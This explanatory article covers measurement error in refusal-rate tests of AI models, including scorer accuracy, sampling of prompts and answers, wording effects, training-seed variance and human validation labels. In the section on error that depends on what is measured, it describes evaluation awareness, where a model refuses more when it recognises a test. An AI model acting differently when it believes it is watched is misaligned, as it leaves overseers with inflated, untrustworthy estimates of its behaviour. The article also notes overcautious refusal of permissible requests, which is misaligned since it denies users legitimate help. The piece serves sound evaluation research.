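# Measurement error in behavioural tests of AI models and its effect on estimated training effects

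## What a refusal rate measures and what it stands in for

A behavioural test of an AI model consists of a set of prompts, a procedure for collecting the model's replies, and a rule for counting how many show some behaviour. Developers and outside evaluators use such tests to learn how often a language model refuses dangerous requests, flatters its users or deceives them. They often run the same test before and after a change in training and treat the difference as the effect of the change. Measurement error is the gap between a test's result and the quantity the tester wanted to know. It arises here because replies vary from one sample to the next, the software that sorts them makes mistakes, and a model may act differently in a test than in ordinary use.

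Suppose a developer tests a chat model on a set of harmful requests, and the model refuses 60% of them. The developer then does safety training, which is further training that rewards the model for declining such requests, and the model now refuses 80% of the same set. Its tendency to refuse has risen by 20 percentage points for those requests under those conditions. But the developer wants to know how the training changed the model's responses to users, and that change may be different. The developer also never sees the 60% and 80% directly, because software sorted the replies into refusals and non-refusals and got some of them wrong.

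### Dispositions and averages

A disposition is a model's tendency to behave in a given way across a stated range of situations. The term comes from philosophy, where the standard example is fragility. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even though it is not breaking, because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough. Nobody can see this just by looking at the glass. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*. On their account, ascribing a disposition to a system means claiming that something in the system and something in the situation together cause the behaviour. Dispositions also come in degrees, and one can compare how strong a disposition is in two systems even if nobody has tested them under identical conditions.

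Dispositions can be sorted by which part of the situation changes the behaviour. A capability varies with the difficulty of the task, as when a model gets fewer sums right as the numbers get longer. A propensity, such as refusal, varies with incentives. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do, and cites the European Union's code of practice for AI as one reason to measure propensities as well as capabilities.

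To measure one, Voudouris and colleagues would hold the model fixed, place features of the situation on a scale before testing, vary those features, and record how the probability of the behaviour changes. For advice that a model should withhold, they suggest varying how well the user justifies the request, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs of monitoring. The result is a curve or surface, which an average refusal rate reduces to one number.

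Their objection to averages uses the example of a cup of tea. Someone with no theory of heat tries to measure its temperature by dipping in eight indicators: some tubes of unknown liquid with a single mark on each, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five of the eight react, so the person concludes that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. This figure tends to rise with heat, but it also depends on which indicators happened to be available, and it gives no basis for conclusions about hotter tea.

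Splitting the test by type of request shows that the refusal example has the same weakness. Suppose half of the test requests are blunt and half come with a claimed professional reason, while in actual use only one harmful request in five is blunt. Here are two ways the test average could rise from 60% to 80%.

| What training did | Blunt requests | Requests with a reason | Average on the test | Average in use |
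|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected blunt requests only | 60% → 100% | 60% → 60% | 60% → 80% | 60% → 68% |
| Affected mostly requests with a reason | 90% → 95% | 30% → 65% | 60% → 80% | 42% → 71% |

The change that users meet is 8 points in one case and 29 in the other, and the test average cannot tell them apart.

Voudouris and colleagues also argue that it is often unclear what a score describes. If a product has a filter that blocks requests before they reach the model, the product's refusal rate describes the model and filter together, and retraining the model may barely change it. They doubt that most tests have construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. They cite its review of 445 benchmarks (standard test sets for language models), in which nearly half aimed to measure phenomena with contested or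 undefined definitions and fewer than one in six used any statistical test to support comparisons. They add that some situations are too dangerous to test, so a model's behaviour in them could only be extrapolated from its behaviour in milder ones.

The programme's proponents concede that AI research has no mature theory of which features of a situation drive a model's behaviour, so the scales they want to vary are still hypotheses.

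### Taking the test rate at face value

None of this machinery is necessary when the refusal rate on a fixed list of requests is itself the target, rather than a sign of some hidden trait. A buyer whose contract demands refusal of 95% of a named list of requests wants the rate on that list, and a developer who checks each new version for backsliding may want only that too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats such a quantity as a legitimate target. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises its February 2026 publication AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, meaning performance across the wider population of similar questions. The evaluator chooses between them and states which one was chosen. The choice matters because two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but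 not in generalized accuracy.

Some researchers doubt that test rates reflect much of an underlying disposition. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title after examining dozens of models with both questionnaires and behavioural tasks. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026), in *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, turned psychological questionnaires into realistic scenarios, ran them on 25 models, and found that models which described themselves as low in impulsiveness often leaned towards impulsive advice. That is a good reason not to measure a model's character by asking the model about it, but it is weaker evidence against a refusal test, which measures what the model does. The same team also found that leading models leaned in quite different directions where human annotators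 disagreed about the best course of action, and took this as a sign that different training produces different dispositions.

There is also some evidence that assuming a propensity is useful. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats propensities as hidden variables in a statistical model and reports that propensities and capabilities together predict performance better than capabilities alone.

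The face-value view is sound as long as the claim is only about the test. Using the test rate to say what users will encounter goes beyond that view and requires what *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) calls the transferability assumption, that performance on a benchmark supports a conclusion about something broader. It does not require a complete theory of causes. An estimate of a training effect can use a less demanding definition of a disposition than that of Voudouris and colleagues, treating it as a rate over stated situations that someone with enough access and patience could count.

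### From use to the observed proportion

The disposition can be expressed as a rate, θ, which is the share of harmful requests the model refuses in actual use, across the stated range of real situations. Three steps separate θ from the refusal rate the developer measures.

The test behaviour rate, φ, is how often the model refuses under test conditions, if every output is scored correctly. In the invented case, φ is 60% before training and 80% after it, and θ is unknown at both times. φ differs from θ when the test requests are a different mix from the real ones, when they come alone rather than in the middle of a long conversation, when the test leaves out the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation), or when the model treats the situation as a test and adjusts its behaviour. Repeating the test doesn't correct any of these differences. Stanford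 AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, describes a coding benchmark whose rankings barely change from run to run. The best-scoring models were the ones that had the tutorial site with the test questions in their training data, so the conclusion that they can code is false even though their scores are reproducible.

Next comes the scorer, which is whatever labels an output: a keyword rule, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. Two numbers describe its mistakes. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true refusals that the scorer labels as refusals. Specificity (Sp) is the share of true non-refusals that it labels as non-refusals. The scored rate, p, is the expected share of test outputs that the scorer labels as refusals, and it has two parts, the refusals caught and the non-refusals wrongly counted:

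p = Se · φ + (1 − Sp) · (1 − φ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this relation, long familiar from medical testing, to language models that act as scorers. It can be rearranged as p = (1 − Sp) + J · φ, where J = Se + Sp − 1 is Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for a scorer whose labels carry no information about the reply. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that if a scorer has the same Se and Sp on two models, the difference in scored rates is J times the true difference.

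Suppose the developer's scorer has Se 0.90 and Sp 0.85 on both versions of the model, so J is 0.75. Before training, 60 of 100 replies are refusals. The scorer correctly labels 54 of them as refusals, but it also labels 6 of the other 40 replies as refusals, perhaps because they open with an apology and then comply. So p is 60%. After training, 80 of 100 replies are refusals. The scorer correctly labels 72 of them and wrongly labels 3 of the other 20 replies as refusals, so p is 75%.

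The developer finally observes the proportion p̂, the share of refusal labels in a finite batch of replies. p̂ differs from p by chance, and the expected size of the difference depends on what φ refers to. If φ refers only to a fixed list of requests, only the randomness of the replies matters. If the list stands for a larger population of similar requests, the list is itself a sample, so NIST's error bars for that case are wider. This is the only step where more data of the same kind reliably reduces the error.

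### Stating the target before measuring

A difference between two observed proportions can estimate several things, and a tester who has not chosen one beforehand will tend to choose the most flattering one later. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about attack success rates, which are the opposite of refusal rates and measure the share of harmful requests on which testers got a model to comply. The paper distinguishes an estimate, which is a number calculated from data, from an estimand, which is the population quantity being estimated. Comparing two estimates makes sense only if their estimands are comparable and the estimates measure them validly. To define the estimand, a tester has to state the criterion of success, the distribution of requests, and the conditions of the test.

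It can be unclear whether a reply counts as a refusal, for example when it declines and then gives half of the answer. It can also be unclear whether the requests are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 10 prompts about political activities from a published list of supposedly harmful requests, and judged that compliance would clearly violate the provider's policy in 1 case, be borderline in 7 and be clearly permissible in 2. On a list like that, a rising refusal rate may show that a model is becoming overcautious. A scorer can apply a bad definition very accurately, and Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement in the Age of AI*, a lecture for economists, separate the definition of a concept from its observation at scale for this kind of reason.

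A refusal rate also depends on the situation, including the user and the system prompt. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) treats validity as a property of a declared comparison, including its outcome, prompts, population and sampling plan, rather than of a scorer alone. The target may be the average rate over everyone who uses the model or the rate in one context, such as a medical assistant with its own system prompt. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) defines these two targets separately, because the first is used to compare models overall and the second to choose a model for a given context.

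*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people change their prompts in response to the model they are using. A difference between two models in use may therefore come from the models, the prompts or both. If the newly trained model refuses more, for example, some users will rephrase and others will give up. Strictly, a training effect is the change in a disposition caused by a training change with other conditions held fixed, so both versions must be tested on the same requests. A company might reasonably want a figure that includes users' reactions, but that is a different quantity and requires a different study.

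Two models with the same average refusal rate can differ greatly in the worst case. Suppose one model has an 80% chance of refusing any request on each try, while another always refuses four requests in five and never refuses the fifth. Both average 80%, but if a user makes every request ten times, the first model refuses all ten tries for about 11% of requests (0.8 to the tenth power), and the second does so for 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta, 50 times each with the randomness of its replies turned up. At least one of the 50 replies complied for 83% of the prompts. Chu and colleagues, who had assembled the prompts, reported 31% for a single try, though with a different judge. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation,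 lists separating best-case or worst-case performance from average reliability among the field's open questions.

Finally, the claim may concern one trained model or the training method in general. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so repeating the same training can produce a model that refuses more or less often. A developer about to release one model needs the effect for that model, while a researcher who writes that this kind of safety training raises refusals is describing an average over possible runs, most of which nobody has carried out.

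For the invented model, the developer could define the training effect as the change in the probability that a single reply is a refusal, from the model just before safety training to the same model after this one run. The probability is averaged over the harmful requests that users of the public assistant sent last month, with the assistant's own system prompt and sampling settings and without any outside filter. This effect is θ after training minus θ before it. Settling for the change in φ is also acceptable, provided the report of the result says so.

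### When the error depends on what is measured

Classical errors, which have mean zero and no relation to the true value, are the least harmful because they make an average noisier without shifting it. Dell and Rambachan warn that errors in AI-generated labels are "unlikely to be classical", and in refusal tests the error can be related to the thing under study in three separate ways.

Scoring error can depend on the true behaviour. With yes-or-no labels this is unavoidable, because a scorer's only possible mistake on a refusal is to miss it, and its only possible mistake on a non-refusal is to count it as a refusal. In the invented case, the scorer is equally good before and after training. Before training, it misses 6 refusals per 100 replies and counts 6 false ones, so the scored rate happens to be correct. After training, it misses 8 and counts 3 false ones, so the scored rate is 5 points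 too low. The net error changes because there are more refusals to miss and fewer non-refusals to miscount. Statisticians call this kind of error non-differential, because its distribution, given the true behaviour, is the same before and after training.

The error can also depend on the training, in which case it is called differential. Suppose the scorer catches 95% of flat refusals and 75% of gentle ones that redirect the user. If three-quarters of the refusals before training are flat, Se is 0.90. If training teaches the model a softer manner and only half are flat afterwards, Se falls to 0.85, and the count understates any increase in refusals. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) allows for this by defining sensitivity and specificity separately for each version under comparison. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) distinguishes two causes of a change in a scorer's error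 rates. The new version may succeed on tasks that are harder to judge, or the scorer may treat its outputs differently even when the task and outcome are the same. Li found the second effect across 35 public submissions of coding agents. Fixed language-model judges wrongly accepted failed work more often as the agents became more capable, with task and outcome held constant.

Finally, the error can depend on how the model responds to being tested, which the literature discusses as evaluation awareness. Suppose the untrained model refuses 60% of harmful requests, whether or not they look like tests. The trained model refuses 90% of the requests it takes for a test and 70% of all others, and it recognises half of the test requests as tests. Then φ is 80%, as before. If nothing in ordinary use looks like a test, θ is 70%, so training has moved the disposition by 10 points while the test shows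 20. Voudouris and colleagues would not call this an error, because they count signs of oversight among the features of a situation to which a propensity responds. It is also not an error if the target is φ. If the target is θ, however, half of the apparent effect is missing in use, and even a scorer with perfect sensitivity and specificity would report the full 20 points.

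## How many prompts, samples and training runs are needed

Suppose for now that the scorer makes no mistakes and that the model behaves in the test as it does in use. The developer's 60% and 80% would still change slightly if someone repeated the test, because a language model picks its words partly at random. They would also change if the test used different requests or reworded the same ones, or if the developer ran the same safety training again. All of this is random error, and more data reduce it only if they are the right kind of data. Extra answers to the same prompts don't reduce the error from the choice of prompts, and the error from the randomness of training remains however many prompts are added.

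Measurement researchers call a procedure reliable if it gives consistent results when repeated. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, another chapter of its textbook, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate. The chapter defines reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the models tested, so it depends on which models those are. Suppose a test's random error has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. If the true refusal rates of a varied group of models have a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability is 96%. Among versions of one model whose true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, it is 32%. A test that ranks different companies' models well may therefore be too noisy to detect the effect of a change in training.

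The standard error is more useful here. It is the standard deviation of an estimate over many repetitions of the test, and the range within two standard errors of the estimate contains the true value about 95% of the time.

### Prompts and repeated answers

Suppose the developer draws n prompts at random from a large population of harmful requests and collects k answers to each. The variance of the observed refusal rate is then

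B/n + W/(nk)

where B is the between-prompt variance, which measures how much the probability of refusal differs from one prompt to the next, and W is the within-prompt variance, which measures how much the answers to a single prompt vary. The standard error is the square root of the total. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 60%, B and W must add up to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Let B be 0.16 and W be 0.08, so that the model nearly always refuses some requests and rarely refuses others.

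| Prompts (n) | Answers to each (k) | Answers in all | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 points |

Collecting ten answers instead of one to each of the same 200 prompts barely reduces the standard error, and even unlimited answers would leave it at 2.8 points. Collecting one answer to each of 1,000 prompts reduces it much more, with half as many answers in total. If a developer cares only about the 200 requests on the list, however, the choice of prompts adds no error, and ten answers per prompt cut the standard error from 2.0 points to 0.6.

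A common mistake is to treat the 2,000 answers as independent observations, which gives a standard error of 1.1 points instead of 2.9. Answers to the same prompt form a cluster. They tend to agree, so they carry less information than answers to different prompts. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) introduced the standard remedy, clustered standard errors, to language model testing and gave formulas for comparing two models. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, reports that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. Small tests are still common. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents refuse biology tasks with a concealed hazard, using 46 such tasks and three runs of each. If B and W were the same there as in the invented case, the standard error would be 6.4 points.

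A developer can estimate B and W with a pilot, for example by giving the model 100 prompts ten times each. The average variance within a prompt gives W. The variance of the 100 prompt averages is slightly larger than B because each average is noisy, so the developer subtracts W/10 from it. With only one answer per prompt, the developer can't separate B from W.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much refusals vary between answers to the same request. Four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices) at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the wording is). A language model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. Across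 five seeds at a fixed temperature, the average share was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Some of these differences arose because the labelling model occasionally gave identical replies different labels. Others depended on having three labels. Merging partial answers with compliance reduced the overall share of requests with more than one label from 24.9% to 17.8%, and merging them with refusals instead reduced it to 11.4%.

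Larsen recommends sampling at least three answers per prompt, because a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1 matched the prompt's majority label only 90.3% of the time. This is good advice for finding the prompts a model handles unreliably. It matters less for the average across prompts, since chance refusals on some prompts tend to offset chance compliance on others. A developer estimating the average over a wide population of prompts should usually add more prompts before sampling more answers to each.

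Lowering the temperature also makes results more repeatable, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against doing so for that reason. A model may refuse at a different rate at temperature 0 than at the setting its users get. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that their Llama-based models complied with more unsafe requests on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while their Mistral models showed no clear difference.

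### Giving both versions the same prompts

A developer estimates a training effect by subtracting one rate from another, so the estimate includes the errors in both. Suppose both versions of the invented model have the variances above. This slightly overstates the error, because at a refusal rate of 80% the variances would add up to only 0.16. If each version gets its own random set of 200 prompts and answers each prompt ten times, the standard error of the difference is 4.1 percentage points.

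Using the same 200 prompts for both is better. A set that happens to contain many easy-to-refuse requests raises both rates, and most of that luck cancels in the subtraction. If r is the correlation, across prompts, between the two versions' probabilities of refusal, the variance of the difference is

2B(1 − r)/n + 2W/(nk)

If r is 0.7, the standard error falls to 2.4 points without any extra testing. A measured increase of 20 points then has a 95% interval of about 15 to 25 points, instead of 12 to 28.

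Pairing also makes repeated answers more useful, because it cancels much of the variance between prompts but none of the variance within them. With one answer per prompt, the paired standard error is 3.6 points, and going from one answer to ten reduces it by a third. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared very many pairs of models, mostly on tests of skills such as mathematics and programming, and found that in paired comparisons the noise from answers typically exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging over repeated answers reduced the difference needed for statistical significance to between 2 and 4 points, from 11 points with separate analysis and single answers. Refusals may behave differently, since many harmful requests get the same response every time, so this is worth checking with a pilot.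 Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends the paired and clustered formulas to any number of models, which is useful for comparing several checkpoints (saved stages of training) at once.

The gain depends on r, which training can lower. If safety training changes the model's response to only one type of request, the two versions' refusals will be less correlated across requests, and less of the error will cancel.

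Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, turned calculations of this kind into a routine for detecting changes after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Kaplan first ran a null test, in which each model answered every question twice and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. Any difference could only be due to chance. On one set of questions, the 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 models, as expected by chance. Kaplan then calculated the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the invented model, with the same prompts for both versions, that is 6.6 points. Kaplan's own refusal test had 35 harmful requests and could detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. One model refused 87% of the requests before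 fine-tuning on correct medical advice and 79% afterwards, a drop that Kaplan could not distinguish from noise.

### The wording of a prompt

Each harmful request on a test list is one of many ways to ask for the same thing. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial and open models on 370 harmful requests, each in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages and an indirect question. Across these forms, GPT-4o's refusal rate stayed between 88% and 92%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranged from 59% to 72%. No change of form made every model less safe, but between 5% and 13% of requests, depending on the model, got a safe reply in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one other. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the original wording five times on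 two of the models at temperature 0, and no additional request produced an unsafe reply, so repeating a single wording would have missed this variation.

The effect of wording can be far larger on harmless requests near the refusal boundary. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) asked a model to recommend local businesses and professionals. The model never refused requests for a list, but for doctors and nursing homes it refused 64% to 84% of requests for advice or requests that mentioned trust.

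If the wording of each request varies independently, it adds to the between-prompt variance, and using more requests averages it out. Suppose that wording accounts for 0.04 of the between-prompt variance of 0.16 in the invented example. With 200 requests and 1,000 answers, collecting one answer to each of five wordings per request gives a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 3.0 for five answers to a single wording. Rewording is therefore slightly better than repeating, although 1,000 different requests would be better than either. The five wordings of a request form a cluster, just as repeated answers do. Kaplan used six wordings per question in two of the tests and found that the correlation among them multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

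A feature that all the prompts share is harder to deal with, because adding more prompts with that feature doesn't average out its effect. For example, the prompts may all reflect one author's style or begin with the same sentence. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) placed an introduction before each request claiming that the user was a lawyer. Rewording that introduction raised the number of refusals from 34 to 57 out of 200 on one model, Apertus, while on Llama the two wordings produced 11 and 12 refusals. A shared wording would cancel out of the estimated training effect if it shifted the model's results by the same amount before and after training, but this can't be assumed, given how differently the rewording affected Apertus and Llama.

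Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, include a separate term for wording in their equation for a score. They prove that if the wordings of a benchmark depend on one another, no analysis of its scores can separate the wording effect from the true rate. They also compared original and reworded versions of eight reasoning and word tasks on seven small open models. In 38 of the 56 combinations, the original wording gave a systematically different score, by as much as 15 points in either direction. These were tests of ability, so the figures may not carry over to refusals. They propose generating many natural rewordings of each question and averaging over them. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses such rewordings to split the variance in scores into parts due to the question and to its wording. Safety benchmarks rarely use rewordings in this way. *Taxonomy and Consistency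 Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found none in its review that systematically tested whether behaviour stays the same when the wording changes.

### Training runs

Everything so far concerns one trained model. A claim about a training method in general also has to account for randomness in training. More prompts cannot average out this randomness, because all of a model's answers come from the same training run.

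Suppose a researcher compares two training methods, and the true refusal rates of models trained by the same method have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With one run per method, the estimated difference has a standard error of at least √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points, even with unlimited prompts. With m runs per method, this minimum falls to 7.1/√m. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, the researcher needs about four runs of each method, and for a difference of 5 points, about sixteen. In practice, the researcher needs somewhat more, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the researcher instead compares one fixed starting model with models trained from it, only the trained models vary, so the standard error with a single run is at least 5 points.

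An experiment by Fraser and colleagues helps show whether 5 points is realistic. They fine-tuned two small models on each of two harmless sets of instructions, repeated each fine-tuning with five random seeds, and gave the resulting models 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model with a billion parameters complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. A range of nine points over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4, part of which comes from the randomness of the answers. Fine-tuning made the models less safe in every case, so the direction of the effect was much more certain than its size.

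Most other measured gaps between seeds are smaller. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with two seeds for each of three safety recipes. The largest gap between seeds at any stage was 2.3 points for unsafe replies to harmful requests, 4.1 points for refusals of political requests, and 8.0 points for refusals of harmless requests that look harmful. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice with two seeds, and its self-interested behaviour shifted by 12.1 points with the first and 12.4 with the second. Two seeds are too few to give much information about the worst case. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied variance in average non-refusal among 150 small models. They attributed about a third of it to the run of pretraining, the long first stage, and about a fifth to the seed of the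 later training, with wide margins of error on both. A claim about how a method affects models in general therefore needs several starting models as well as several seeds.

Kaplan also found that the same unmodified model gave results up to about 3 points apart when tested on different server instances. Running both versions of a model on the same server avoids this.

### When the count is zero

After safety training, a model may comply with none of the test requests in an especially dangerous category. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, even though the true compliance rate may be above zero. A more useful measure is the upper 95% limit, the true rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no compliant answers. If each of n independent answers has probability q of being compliant, the chance of seeing none is (1 − q)^n, which equals 5% when q is approximately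 3/n. No compliance in 1,000 answers is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 compliant answers per million such requests.

Zhou and colleagues, for example, repeated prompts and found no new unsafe outcomes among 370 requests, and they gave an upper limit of 1.0%. The rule of three gives 0.8%. Their limit is slightly higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows for error in both directions.

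Clustering also affects this limit. Suppose the developer gives the model each of 200 requests ten times and it never complies. The upper limit on the average compliance rate for those 200 requests is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. For the wider population of requests, the safe limit is 3/200, or 1.5%, because the model might always comply with one request in a hundred, and the 200 tested might include none of those requests.

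Detecting a change in the rate of a rare behaviour takes more data than setting an upper limit on that rate. Kaplan calculates that detecting the difference between rates of 0.4% and 0.9% 80% of the time requires about 4,000 independent replies from each model. If clustering triples the variance, the number rises to about 12,000. Kaplan adds that Betley and colleagues' test for broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning has eight questions, so it provides only eight independent units however many replies a researcher collects. If a developer sees no compliance in 1,000 independent replies before training and none in 1,000 after it, the training may still have cut the rate from 0.2% to 0.02%, or raised it from 0.02% to 0.2%.

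## Measuring the scorer's mistakes

The error bars in the last section assumed a perfect scorer. To find out how often a real scorer errs, the developer needs a validation sample, a set of outputs labelled both by the scorer and by a source the developer trusts, usually people. The developer can then compare the two sets of labels to estimate the scorer's sensitivity and specificity.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

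People can't label refusals consistently without a written definition. Flat refusals and full answers are easy to label, but published rules treat the replies in between quite differently. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, count a reply as a refusal only if the assistant states that it can't, won't or may not do what the user asked. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) goes by what the user receives, and counts a reply as a refusal if it changes the subject, offers only cautions, or stays on the subject but leaves out the usable details. If a user asks how to make a poison and gets a short lecture on laboratory safety, the reply is a refusal under the second rule, but not under the first unless the model also states that it is declining.

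Partial help is the most common source of dispute. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) groups partial answers with refusals. Other studies keep more categories, and *RefusalBench* (2026) uses five: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no response. Labelling in fine categories and merging them afterwards is safer, because the developer can then check whether the result depends on the merging, as Larsen's did.

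A model can also comply with a request but give a useless answer. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to design toxic proteins and checked the results with software that predicts whether a sequence is a plausible protein and whether it is toxic. Ten of the models refused nothing, yet the share of their replies that passed every check ranged from 0% to 24.4%. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, but about 24% of replies passed for both. A scorer that labels an implausible sequence as a non-refusal is correct, but a developer who wants to know how dangerous the replies are needs a different label.

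### Drawing and labelling the sample

A simple random sample of replies is valid but often inefficient. In the data that *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used to check its classifier, 86% of replies were refusals and only 3.8% were compliant. A random sample of 500 replies with that mix would contain about 19 compliant ones. Even if the scorer got all 19 right, its specificity could still be as low as 85%.

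The usual remedy is to divide the replies into groups, called strata, and sample at random from each. The scorer's label is a convenient way to group them because every reply already has one. Suppose the developer has 1,000 replies from the model before safety training, of which the scorer labelled 600 as refusals and 400 as non-refusals. The developer samples 200 from each group. People check these and find real refusals in 180 of the 200 replies labelled as refusals and 30 of the 200 labelled as non-refusals.

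Each sampled reply in the first group stands for three replies, and each one in the second group stands for two. With those weights, sensitivity is 540/600, or 90%, and specificity is 340/400, or 85%. Without them, these counts give incorrect figures of 180/210, or 86%, for sensitivity and 170/190, or 89%, for specificity.

The correction can be much larger. *DDOR* (2026) checked a small trained classifier, Qwen3Guard, on 200 replies it had labelled as refusals and 200 it had not. Three experts found 6 errors in the first group and none in the second, so the raw counts give a specificity of 97% and a sensitivity of 100%. If the classifier labelled 90% of replies as refusals in actual use, the same findings would imply a specificity of only 79%. If it labelled 10% as refusals, specificity would be 99.7%, but the sensitivity estimate would become doubtful. Finding no missed refusals in 200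 replies is consistent with a miss rate of up to 1.5%, and a 1.5% miss rate among the other 90% of replies would lower sensitivity to 88%.

In the invented case, 400 labels give 95% intervals of about 87% to 93% for Se and 79% to 90% for Sp. Many published checks are much smaller. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) validated a judge on 100 replies and then applied it to 3,200. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) used 50, half of them labelled as refusals by its panel of three scorers. With 25 replies from each group, the developer's intervals would be roughly 78% to 96% for Se and 63% to 95% for Sp, too wide to be much use.

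The sample should cover the same kinds of request as the test and include replies from both the original and the trained model, since a scorer may treat the two differently. Labellers shouldn't know which model wrote a reply, because they may judge replies from the safety-trained model more leniently and make training appear to have an effect when it had none. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* also hid the automatic verdict and the stratum from its labeller, and shuffled the rows.

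At least two people should label each reply independently before they discuss it. Quan and colleagues had two annotators, who agreed on 90.5% of 200 replies and settled the rest by discussion. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* used three annotators and took the majority label. The developer should keep the original labels as well as the settled ones, because the settled labels don't show how often people disagreed. One person labelled all 100 replies in *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, so there is no way to estimate how often that person was wrong.

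### Errors in the human labels

Quan and colleagues report that their annotators agreed 90.5% of the time. Two people would agree that often if each mislabelled 5% of replies, independently of the other. This doesn't prove that the annotators were wrong 5% of the time, since they may have made some of the same mistakes, but it shows roughly how much error a respectable agreement figure allows.

Such errors make a scorer look worse than it is. Suppose the developer's scorer has a true Se of 0.90 and Sp of 0.85, and the trusted labels come from one person who mislabels 5% of refusals and 5% of non-refusals at random. The scorer will appear to have Se 0.87 and Sp 0.80 on replies from the original model, and Se 0.89 and Sp 0.72 on replies from the trained model. Specificity seems to fall by 8 points although the scorer hasn't changed. This happens because the trained model refuses more often,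 so mislabelled refusals make up a larger share of the replies labelled as non-refusals. A developer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the scorer performs differently on the trained model.

If people and the scorer tend to err on the same replies, the bias can go the other way and make the scorer look more accurate than it is. Leaving out disputed replies has a similar effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the trained classifier WildGuard matched human labels on 96.3% of replies, while its three annotators matched one another on 89.7% to 95.3%. It concludes that WildGuard agrees with people at least as well as they agree with each other. But the comparison favours WildGuard, because the 96.3% covers only replies on which the annotators agreed. The disputed replies were partial answers that WildGuard labelled as refusals.

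Adding labellers won't settle a dispute about what "refusal" means. If the written rule leaves it unclear whether some replies are refusals, the developer can calculate the result twice, once counting them as refusals and once not counting them as refusals, and report both results.

### Keyword rules, trained classifiers and judges

The simplest scorers search for set phrases. *SLDR* (2026), which proposes a defence against malicious fine-tuning, labels a reply as a refusal if it contains any of six strings, including "sorry" and "it is not". This rule would mislabel a recipe as a refusal if it said "it is not necessary to peel the potatoes". More often, keyword rules miss refusals that use unlisted wording. Trained classifiers instead learn from labelled examples, and language-model judges are general-purpose models that follow written instructions.

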